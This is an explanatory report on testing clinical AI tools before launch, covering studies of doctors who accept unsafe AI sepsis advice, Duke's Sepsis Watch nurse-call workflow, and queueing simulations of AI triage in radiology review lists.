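The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack. The equipment worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors, and just six of those were senior. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on something, as a sign of attention.

Nagendran and colleagues report an average of 704 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe, an increase of 37 per cent. The doctors evidently noticed something odd, but they did not look more at the patient's chart, the monitor or the mannequin than they did after safe advice.

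They may not have needed to, because a doctor who has just examined a patient with high blood pressure can reject a huge vasopressor dose from memory. A subtler error would be harder to catch this way. For example, a dose might suit most patients but not one who has already had several litres of fluid, and the doctor would need to check the chart to see that.

The explanations did not get clearly more attention when the advice was unsafe, either. Each drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The explanations described how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the patient data that mattered most and the most influential past cases. The researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so they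 could not test whether a better or worse explanation would have changed the decision.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings for each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Relying on questionnaires in a rehearsal can therefore be misleading, because participants can sincerely praise a feature they barely used.

### A nurse who tries to change the doctor's mind

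Each doctor had two unsafe cases. In one of them, the nurse argued with the doctor after the doctor had decided whether to stop the advice. The nurse had three scripted attempts, which touched on the technology's benefits and limits and on the law.

Two of the 38 doctors (5 per cent) changed their minds. Both were juniors who switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. The abstract describes this as persuading doctors to change their dose, but the results section shows that they were deciding whether to stop the automatic treatment.

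The low figure suggests that doctors resist bad advice from a colleague well, though with 38 doctors the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent. It is weaker evidence of whether a nurse can change the mind of a doctor who has accepted dangerous advice, because few doctors had accepted the unsafe advice and none of them switched to stopping it. An organisation that counts on nurses to catch such errors would need to rehearse that directly, with real nurses who know the patient and can use their own words.

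### Why a real ward could be harder

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation suite could not reproduce the competing demands of an intensive care unit. The doctors had one patient at a time and no time limit, and took an average of 5.4 minutes over each case. They also knew that researchers were recording their decisions and that the system had passed tests only on stored data, which gave them a reason to be wary.

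Nagendran and colleagues deliberately chose extreme doses, which are easier to recognise as unsafe, to find a lower limit on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. The rate for borderline errors could be much higher.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The share of wrong advice was close to that in the Imperial study, so frequent errors alone do not make people catch them. The radiologists probably did worse because a wrong category on an ambiguous scan looks more plausible than a tenfold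 overdose.

Such mistakes are examples of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. In the Imperial study, rejecting advice took one spoken answer. Doctors might follow more unsafe advice in a hospital where rejecting it means cancelling an order, entering another and typing a reason.

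Time pressure may affect how large people's errors are more than how often they accept wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with AI help. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI answer in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent. The rate stayed about the same when they had to hurry, but their estimates appeared to be further from the truth. Separately, a heavy workload makes flags wait longer.

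### When errors are rare

The Imperial doctors saw an unsafe recommendation in one of every three cases on average. On a ward where 2 per cent of the advice is unsafe, a doctor would see about one unsafe recommendation in every 50. People tend to miss things they rarely find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory test in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

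The effect seems to hold for experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 screening radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of the scans they read, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work.

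The rarity of true cases was not the only difference between the two settings, since the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The cause matters little for planning a rehearsal, because either way the experts performed much better in a laboratory session full of true cases than they did in the clinic.

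If rarity raised the miss rate in the same proportion, the Imperial doctors would miss about 43 per cent of unsafe advice instead of 17 per cent. This estimate is rough, because spotting a faint shadow on a scan differs from judging a dose. The doctors would probably also stop less safe advice, since people who expect few errors raise fewer false alarms.

A recent error can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked an AI agent's work for hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the order of cases in a simulation may affect its results. Each Imperial doctor saw two extreme recommendations within an hour, and the first may have made them more alert to the second.

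*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but left the low-prevalence effect intact. The cameras may therefore have improved the Imperial doctors' performance, but that gain would not protect them once errors became rare.

Planting extra targets did help in Becker and colleagues' own experiments. Students looking for a letter T among Ls found more of the rare real targets when the researchers mixed in known ones and pointed them out afterwards. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Airports already add fictitious weapons to X-ray images of luggage in this way. A hospital could plant invented flags in a review queue, provided the software intercepts them before anyone treats a patient. Planting an unsafe dose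 at a real bedside would be much riskier, because a doctor might accept it.

### Imperfect advice for 228 American doctors

A larger experiment tested advice that was wrong in less obvious ways. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians made treatment decisions online about complex sepsis cases drawn from real patients. The advice came from a working model that finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died.

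The model's choices scored better overall than the treating doctors' choices on the stored records of 6,928 patients, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would have missed this weakness in the cases where doctors most want help.

Each physician saw four to six cases and chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Five specialists had rated every option beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Everyone also decided one case without the AI.

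| Condition | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |
| Always following the recommended treatment (calculated) | 31.8% |

A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would compare it with doctors working alone, and none of the three forms of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over that. The single recommendation came closest, but its advantage of nine percentage points could still be due to chance (p = 0.077). Sivaraman and colleagues instead emphasise the finding that physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than if they had always followed it.

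The physicians were not especially good at telling good recommendations from poor ones. They chose the AI's recommended treatment 8.0 per cent of the time when working alone and 26.8 per cent of the time when they saw the recommendation. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The Imperial doctors were much better at telling safe advice from unsafe advice, presumably because the unsafe doses were extreme.

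Many of the American physicians protected themselves from poor recommendations by adapting them. They often chose a treatment one step away, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressors. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. A rehearsal should also record what people do instead of following a recommendation, because recording only "accepted" or "rejected" would miss this behaviour.

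One physician wrote of the AI, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Only seven participants reported that the advice made them think harder, five of them in the group that saw a single recommendation. The experiment had no bedside, nurse or senior colleague, and the physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. It provides better evidence about how doctors handle subtle errors than the Imperial study does, but none about escalation.

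### What regulators ask for

Medical device makers already run exercises like the Imperial one, which regulators call simulated-use testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its expectations in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers generally follow it when seeking approval for a device whose misuse could cause serious harm.

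The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, which could seriously harm someone if a user does them wrongly or skips them. For a sepsis adviser, rejecting a dangerous dose would be one. Representative users then carry out every critical task with the final design, in conditions realistic enough to bring out the mistakes they would make at work. They first receive the same training as real users would, then wait before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. The FDA sets no pass mark, but it expects the manufacturer to investigate each error, find its cause and decide whether a design change would reduce the risk.

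The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, meaning people whose work or abilities lead them to use the device differently. Nurses and doctors would normally be separate groups. The Imperial results are a reason to separate junior and senior doctors too, since they differed so much in how often they asked for help.

Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. The formula used for the CONCERN sessions gives a 79 per cent chance that a mistake made by one user in ten will appear at least once. The nurse in the Imperial study swayed two doctors out of 38, and a test with 15 doctors would have had only a 56 per cent chance of showing this. A test this small also cannot precisely estimate how often users will accept bad advice.

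Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The Imperial researchers' last question, whether the doctor would stop the automatic treatment, comes close to testing the ability to interrupt the system.

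These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not require a simulation or set a number of participants, so a provider could try to comply by adding a stop button and a warning in the manual. A simulated-use test would show whether doctors press the button when they should. Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer that relies on senior doctors to catch what junior doctors miss could treat the call for help as a critical task and have a real senior doctor answer the phone during the test.

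## Duke's Sepsis Watch: the call from the monitoring nurse to the emergency doctor

The CONCERN sessions and the Imperial simulation both ended before the point where someone would make a telephone call. At Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, a call is the main step between the flag and the treatment. Sepsis Watch, which the hospital launched in November 2018, scores emergency patients for sepsis risk. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital checks the scores on a tablet and calls the emergency doctor about patients with worrying scores. Duke ran the software silently for three months before launch and trained the nurses in person, but the three main papers by its staff do not describe a rehearsal of the call.

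### From score to treatment

The emergency department sees about 200 patients a day. Every hour, the model estimates each adult's probability of developing sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis. The tablet shows a black card for a patient who meets the criteria, a red card for one at high risk (a score above 60 per cent), and orange and yellow cards for medium and low risk.

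The nurse with the tablet belongs to the rapid response team, which helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. Under the original rule, described in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), she had to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every black or red card. She could not diagnose or treat sepsis herself. If the doctor ruled it out, she moved the card to a list of screened patients. If the doctor agreed, she moved it to a treatment list and checked over the next six hours that the emergency staff had completed each test and given each drug.

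Duke's clinicians wanted this last step because they believed most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) gives figures from before the launch that fit this view. Within three hours, 90 per cent of emergency patients with sepsis had a blood culture, 77 per cent had a lactate test and 62 per cent had antibiotics, but only 51 per cent had all three.

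### Why Duke put a nurse in between

An earlier warning system at Duke sent pop-ups to the staff treating the patient. It fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. The Sepsis Watch team therefore decided that a nurse should screen the flags first and phone the emergency doctor about the ones that mattered.

Rapid response nurses were a natural choice to monitor Sepsis Watch. Hao (2023) explains in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that emergency doctors had no time to watch another app, while these nurses already spent their shifts looking out for patients in trouble.

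The screening was needed because red cards had a positive predictive value of only 20 per cent. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk. Of those seven, one or two would be true cases.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports that doctors said they were more likely to ignore an automatic alert than a nurse's call, and that the call got their attention at once and tired them less. The drawback of using a nurse is the delay until she can act on the flag, and then until the doctor is available.

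### Three months of silence

During the silent run, Sepsis Watch received live patient data for the first time, and the developers began by checking for data faults. A hospital may change how its records name a drug or laboratory test, and a model trained on older records then fails to recognise it. The team matched the live data to the model's inputs, had clinicians check the result, and tested every step from patient record to tablet.

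The team also agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. Twenty-one patients a day is fewer than one an hour on average, but flags can bunch together when the department is busy. Because a silent run records the time of every flag, planners can check the hour with the most flags as well as the average.

To check accuracy, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, when it was presumably clearer whether the patient had sepsis. A sample of 50 can reveal a badly chosen threshold but is too small to estimate the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) precisely. If 10 of the 50 flags are correct, the true share could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent.

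Reviewing flagged cases also cannot show which patients the model missed. One emergency doctor later told Sandhu that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. Reviewers can find such cases in a silent run if they also check patients who developed sepsis but were not flagged.

Data from the silent run can also show whether a flag arrives in time to be useful. Another doctor complained that every order for a blood culture brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The hospital's definition of sepsis probably explains this. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, which tested the model on stored records, counted a patient as septic only if somebody had ordered a blood culture. On that definition, a black card can appear only after someone on staff has thought of infection. During the silent run, engineers could have counted how many flags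 came after the doctor's own orders, though Duke's papers do not report such a count.

The team behind another sepsis model took more care over this. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, Wardi says his team chose not to focus on patients who arrive with obvious signs of sepsis, because a flag adds little once staff have recognised it. They ran the model silently for nine months and studied the cases in which it misfired.

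Duke's clinical leaders could see live scores during the run and had instructions to contact a patient's team if the patient needed immediate action, so the run was not perfectly silent. Each such call slightly contaminates the data, but letting a patient deteriorate to keep the data clean would be hard to defend.

The silent run may also be the last good chance to measure the model's accuracy. After launch, a doctor may treat a flagged patient early enough that the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, so a correct flag looks like a false alarm. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback complicates any later retraining of the model.

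### What reviewers say about silent runs

Recent reviews support silent running, although hospitals still have no agreed way to do it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends a silent stage because live data reflect the hospital's current mix of patients, its working conditions and the variation in how staff collect data, which stored records may not. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, considers silent running a useful step between tests on stored data and unrestricted use.

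An international project called CANAIRI is now writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine, according to Adelaide University. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), which Mark Sendak of Duke co-wrote, argues that testing AI locally is valuable.

Mandatory silent trials would probably prevent many bad launches, but even after three months of perfect data from a silent trial, a hospital would not know whether the doctor would answer the nurse's call, believe the nurse, or pass the message to the person who gives the antibiotics.

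### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the company whose record system Duke uses, also sells a sepsis prediction model that many US hospitals adopted. In 2021, researchers published an external validation, which tested the model outside the setting where Epic developed it. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the model was substantially less accurate in later evaluations than Epic had claimed in its marketing.

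A hospital could have caught this kind of fault by running the model silently for a few months and counting the correct flags, false alarms and missed patients. It could then have raised the threshold, demanded improvements or declined to launch. Instead, nurses in many hospitals had to respond to alerts from a product that worked less well than promised. This happened partly because no single US body approves such tools before use, so hospitals often have to validate them themselves, and many lack a team like Duke's.

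Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found that its model improved outcomes. The company has since released a second version, which it says performs better. Scientific American cites no independent test of the new version, so a hospital that switches to it still has the same reason to run it silently first.

The same caution applies to using Sepsis Watch outside Duke. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a study that tested the model on 205,005 patient encounters from four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health.

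### Training for the nurses, a briefing for the doctors

Duke involved frontline staff in the design from early on. Rapid response nurses met the interface designers repeatedly, and two emergency doctors and the emergency department's nursing director joined the team. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the rapid response nurses and the emergency department staff, who had had little contact with each other.

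In training, staff refreshed the nurses' knowledge of sepsis, then showed them the workflow on a test version of the app filled with invented patients. The nurses worked through the steps themselves, asked questions and discussed who was responsible for what. The first nurse on duty on launch day had helped design the system, and her tablet held the emergency clinicians' contact details and a map of the department.

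The doctors, who did not work with the app, got much less preparation. The team spoke at faculty meetings and sent emails, and on launch day the department's medical director told doctors to expect calls starting at noon.

The papers mention an end-to-end test of the workflow and report that clinical leaders tried it out during the silent run. Either could have included a practice call, but the papers do not mention one, nor do they describe any training session in which a nurse rang an emergency doctor or someone playing one.

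### Calling up the hierarchy

From January to April 2019, Sandhu interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight rapid response nurses, four of whom had helped to develop the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish also observed the staff at work. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that a new AI system breaks working relationships and that someone has to repair them. At Duke, the nurses did most of this repair.

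Much of the difficulty with these calls concerned rank. Doctors normally tell nurses what to do, but now a nurse who had never seen the patient was calling a senior doctor to ask about a diagnosis. According to Hao, one nurse's first reaction was "Are you kidding me?"

Many doctors did not know what the calls were for. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that doctors lacked awareness during the first few weeks, despite the faculty meetings. Nurses told Sandhu that doctors had asked them who they were, and that some doctors feared a malpractice suit if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. A single practice call to a doctor who had missed the meetings could have revealed these problems before launch.

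The difference in rank also weakened the nurse's role as a check on the doctor. One nurse told Sandhu that she would not argue with a doctor who was not worried about sepsis, because the doctor knew the patient and she was looking at a screen. Another thought that urging a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". This deference is reasonable when four out of five red cards are false alarms, but the workflow that Duke's papers describe gives the nurse no senior colleague to turn to if a doctor wrongly dismisses a real case.

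### Finding the right moment

The nurses worked out for themselves when to call. They avoided shift changes and often grouped patients from the same area of the department into one call. Many began by asking whether it was a good time. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that nurses asked doctors how they were doing to judge the doctors' mood.

Hao reports that the nurses decided to make only one call a day. This is hard to reconcile with Sandhu's account and would defeat the purpose of a model that predicts four hours ahead.

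Most nurses had little trouble reaching a doctor, but one said it could take an hour or two if the doctor was resuscitating another patient. Nurses also sometimes waited to call until the patient's record held more information, because they felt uneasy calling with so little. The score can be almost an hour old, so with a two-hour wait for the doctor, up to three of the model's four hours of warning may pass before anyone discusses the patient.

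For the doctors, every call was an interruption. One told Sandhu that the calls came at random times and were even less helpful when they contained nothing new. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call if the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, which removed some of the least useful calls. A few practice calls about typical black-card patients would probably have led to the same change.

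After the call, the attending physician still had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse, who might be anywhere in the department. For treatments that a doctor had already ordered, the rapid response nurse at first rang a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team found that this did not work well and had the rapid response nurse ring the bedside nurse directly. The team also began using a feature of the record system that shows which doctor is covering each patient.

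### Explaining a score without reasons

Duke chose accuracy over explanations. Its model combines many measurements over time, and even its developers cannot easily trace how it does so for one patient. The treatment for sepsis is also largely the same whatever the cause. The choice was defensible for the model, but it left the nurse to explain why a patient who looked well had a red card. Dina Sarro, a nurse on the project, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

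The nurses solved this by reading the patient's chart before calling. They could then mention the cough, the test results and the drugs already ordered, which gave the doctor something to reason about and showed that the nurse had prepared. The designers had not planned this step, and the workflow diagrams allowed no time for it. They also allowed no time for the paper forms that nurses began filling in because the app had too little room for comments. The next version of the app, in January 2019, raised the comment limit from 80 characters to 200.

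This makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed. According to a summary by Royer (2020), Elish and Watkins wonder whether care improved because the calls kept sepsis in the doctors' minds rather than because the model chose the right patients. Duke planned to compare care before and after launch, which cannot separate the two explanations.

Hospital managers reported far fewer deaths, on evidence that Hao describes as anecdotal. The review that mentions Summa Health credits Sepsis Watch with better treatment and quotes 62 per cent of patients receiving antibiotics on time, but that figure is Duke's performance before the launch.

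### A script for rehearsing the call

Duke's experience suggests that in a practice call, a working rapid response nurse should phone a working emergency doctor who did not help design the system, while a facilitator introduces scripted events and an observer notes the times.

| Moment | What the nurse does | Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Reads the chart and finds the responsible doctor on the real contact list | The listed doctor went home an hour ago |
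| Opening | Gives her name and role and asks whether the doctor has a minute | The doctor has never heard of the system |
| Message | Gives the patient's name, bed and risk level, two or three facts from the chart, and any treatment already ordered; asks whether the doctor suspects sepsis | The doctor asks why the score is high |
| Decision | Repeats the doctor's decision to treat, watch or rule out, and asks who will tell the bedside nurse | The doctor says "fine" and hangs up |
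| Disagreement | States her concern once and agrees a time to check again; if she still fears for the patient, rings a second doctor named in advance | The patient's blood pressure falls ten minutes later |
| No answer | Tries again after a fixed time, then rings the next person on the list | The doctor is resuscitating another patient |

When the doctor asks why the score is high, the nurse can honestly say that the score comes with no explanation and that about one red card in five is correct, then report the findings in the chart. The nurse should practise saying this aloud, because it is awkward to tell a busy senior doctor for the first time.

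The rehearsal should cover disagreement in both directions, since staff may object to acting on a flag as well as to ignoring one. Scientific American describes a sepsis alert in a Nevada emergency department that led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman. The bedside nurse, Adam Hart, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, fearing that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor who happened to overhear the argument ordered a different treatment. A hospital should decide before launch whom nurses call when they disagree about a flag and no doctor is nearby.

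The hospital also has to choose how long a call can go unanswered before it passes to the second person on the list. Fifteen minutes might be a sensible starting point for a model with a four-hour horizon, and the rehearsal would show whether the second person can take the call. Before a wearable monitor launched at UC Davis Health in California, nurses there asked how quickly they should respond to its alerts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, says managers had few clear answers.

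The practice calls can use patients from the silent run. Duke's clinical leaders had already reviewed 50 high-risk cases. A practice set of ten cases with the names removed, including two true sepsis cases, would match the share of red cards that are correct on a real shift. Twenty 15-minute calls with four people each would take 20 hours of staff time, compared with the estimated 8,000 or so hours Duke spent on the whole project.

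Some of the rehearsed calls should end with the doctor ruling out sepsis. The observer can then ask the bedside nurse what she thinks the plan is. If she is still preparing antibiotics, she has not heard the doctor's decision. A similar communication failure had more frightening consequences after a school in Baltimore County cancelled a gun alert.

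## Computer simulation of a radiology review queue

Duke's team decided before launch that one nurse should receive at most four high-risk alerts an hour. A queue simulation can show how long flags would wait under such a limit and which patients would wait longer if the hospital changed it.

Several research groups have applied the method to AI triage in radiology. The software examines each new scan and moves it up the reading list if there is a suspected urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung or a stroke. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the software mainly affects how long each one waits. The FDA authorised the first such product in 2018 and had cleared more than 87 by late 2025, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

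### Why waits grow so fast

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes a review queue with three numbers. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of flags that arrive per hour. The review rate, μ, is the number of flags one reviewer can clear per hour. The number of reviewers is c. Together they give the utilisation, the share of the team's capacity that the flags take up:

utilisation = λ ÷ (cμ)

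A fourth quantity, the average wait, is linked to the length of the queue by Little's law:

average number of flags waiting = λ × average wait

If 16 flags arrive an hour and eight are waiting on average, Little's law gives an average wait of half an hour. The law holds for any queue that stays stable in the long run, whatever order the reviewers work in.

Suppose two reviewers take an average of six minutes over each flag. Each clears 10 an hour, so together they can clear 20. The standard two-server model assumes that flags arrive at random and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. For 16 flags an hour, the calculation runs as follows:

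1. Utilisation is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8.
2. The chance that a new flag finds both reviewers busy is 2 × 0.8² ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.71.
3. A flag that finds both busy waits an average of 1 ÷ (20 − 16) hours, or 15 minutes.
4. The average wait for all flags is 0.71 × 15, or about 11 minutes.

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Flags per hour | Utilisation | Chance both reviewers are busy | Average wait | Flags waiting |
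|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 33% | 2 minutes | 0.3 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 71% | 11 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 85% | 26 minutes | 8 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 93% | 56 minutes | 18 |

At 20 flags an hour, the queue grows without limit.

A team that can clear 20 flags an hour will sometimes have a backlog even if only 19 arrive an hour on average. No flag would wait if they came at even intervals and each took exactly six minutes to review. When flags arrive at random, the reviewers are sometimes idle and cannot save that time for the next rush. The closer the team is to full capacity, the longer it takes to work off each rush.

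The 56-minute wait is a long-run average. A queue that starts the morning empty would take days to settle at that level, so the average wait in a single eight-hour shift would be shorter. This is one reason to use a simulation, which can follow the queue hour by hour as arrivals and staffing change.

### Priority moves the waiting around

Now suppose software marks four of the 19 flags an hour as urgent, and each reviewer takes an urgent one next after finishing the current flag. The urgent flags wait an average of 3.5 minutes and the other 15 wait an average of 69 minutes. The average over all 19 is still 56 minutes, because the reviewers work no faster than before.

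Software also misses some urgent cases, and those wait with the rest. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, allow for this with a weighted average:

average wait of urgent cases = sensitivity × wait with priority + (1 − sensitivity) × wait without priority

With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the urgent cases in the example wait 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 69, or about 10 minutes on average, compared with 56 minutes without the software. But the one urgent patient in ten whose case the software misses waits 69 minutes, 14 minutes longer than they would without it.

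### A simulated X-ray list in Hamburg

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, studied these long waits with data from a university hospital in Hamburg. Over two separate weeks, they timed how fast 1,408 chest X-rays arrived and how fast radiologists finished the reports. The reporting times included breaks and phone calls. An expert labelled 600 X-rays to show how common eight findings were. The most urgent, pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), appeared in 3.8 per cent.

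The simulation then generated about a million X-rays over 11,000 simulated days. Each joined a reading list, which a virtual radiologist worked through at speeds drawn from the hospital's records. When the scans were read in order of arrival, reports took 80 minutes on average, the same as in the real hospital. This match is a useful check, although the researchers had built the model from the same two weeks of data.

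They compared this order with several versions of AI priority, in which the software sorted scans by the most urgent finding it detected. One version used a strict threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of scans without a pneumothorax and missed 18 per cent of those with one. Another used a looser threshold that missed 5 per cent but wrongly flagged 20 per cent. A third added a maximum wait to the strict version, after which a scan went to the front of the queue. The table gives the average and longest reporting times in minutes.

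| Reading rule | Pneumothorax: average | Pneumothorax: longest | Normal scan: average | Normal scan: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI priority, strict threshold | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI priority, looser threshold | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| Strict threshold with maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

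Prioritizing scans with AI cut the average wait for a pneumothorax by more than half, but the longest wait rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20. For congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, the longest wait more than doubled, from about 15 hours to about 34. These extreme waits occurred because the software wrongly put some scans at the end of the list.

Setting a maximum wait added three minutes to the average pneumothorax report time but took more than three hours off the longest. Baltruschat and colleagues claim that it brought the longest pneumothorax time back to the current standard. This slightly overstates the result, since 979 minutes is still about an hour and a half longer than the standard's 890. For congestion, the longest time with the maximum wait was 1,357 minutes, well above the 916 without AI.

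The looser threshold missed about 70 per cent fewer pneumothoraces, which probably matters more than the increase in the longest pneumothorax time shown in the table. The longest time is a single case out of tens of thousands, and even a 5 per cent miss rate leaves enough missed cases for one to arrive on a day when waits are very long. The table does not show how many patients waited dangerously long, so a hospital running its own simulation should also count the urgent patients who wait longer than, say, two hours.

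The simulation may underestimate the software's error rates. The developers trained the software mostly on X-rays of outpatients, but most of the hospital's patients were inpatients, and Baltruschat and colleagues expect it to be less accurate there. A silent run would supply local error rates for the simulation. The ranking also ignored severity, so a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) went ahead of a large area of collapsed lung tissue.

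### The FDA's model and a Chicago hospital

Researchers at the FDA developed a more general model, QuCAD, which anyone can download. Thompson and colleagues described the mathematics in a 2023 paper and checked it against simulation. In one example, a single radiologist takes ten minutes per scan, a tenth of patients have the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of about 89 per cent.

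For a single reader, the average wait without software is:

average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × reading time

At a utilisation of 0.8, the calculated wait without the software is 40 minutes. According to the paper's summary plot, the software saves a patient with the disease about 36 minutes. The paper's text gives the saving as about an hour, which cannot be right because it is longer than the whole wait. At a utilisation of 0.3, patients wait only about four minutes without the software, so it can save them little time.

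Thompson and colleagues also estimate how the time saved would affect patients' health. They cite an analysis of stroke trials in which 3.9 per cent of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they were treated. On that basis, saving 36 minutes would help about 9 per cent of patients. The estimate assumes that every minute saved on the reading list brings treatment forward by a minute. If the radiologist then spends half an hour trying to reach the stroke doctor, the patient loses most of the benefit.

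The FDA group compared the model with measured times in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025). They examined 11,252 chest scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at a university hospital in Chicago. For patients who had a clot, they compared the time from scan to first report before and after the hospital introduced triage software.

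| | Before AI | After AI | Measured saving (95% interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The model correctly predicted that the software would help in working hours and make little difference at other times. The difference arises because radiologists are busier in working hours. With three radiologists and an average reading time of 6.15 minutes, the study's arrival rates imply a utilisation of about 0.94 in working hours and 0.64 outside them.

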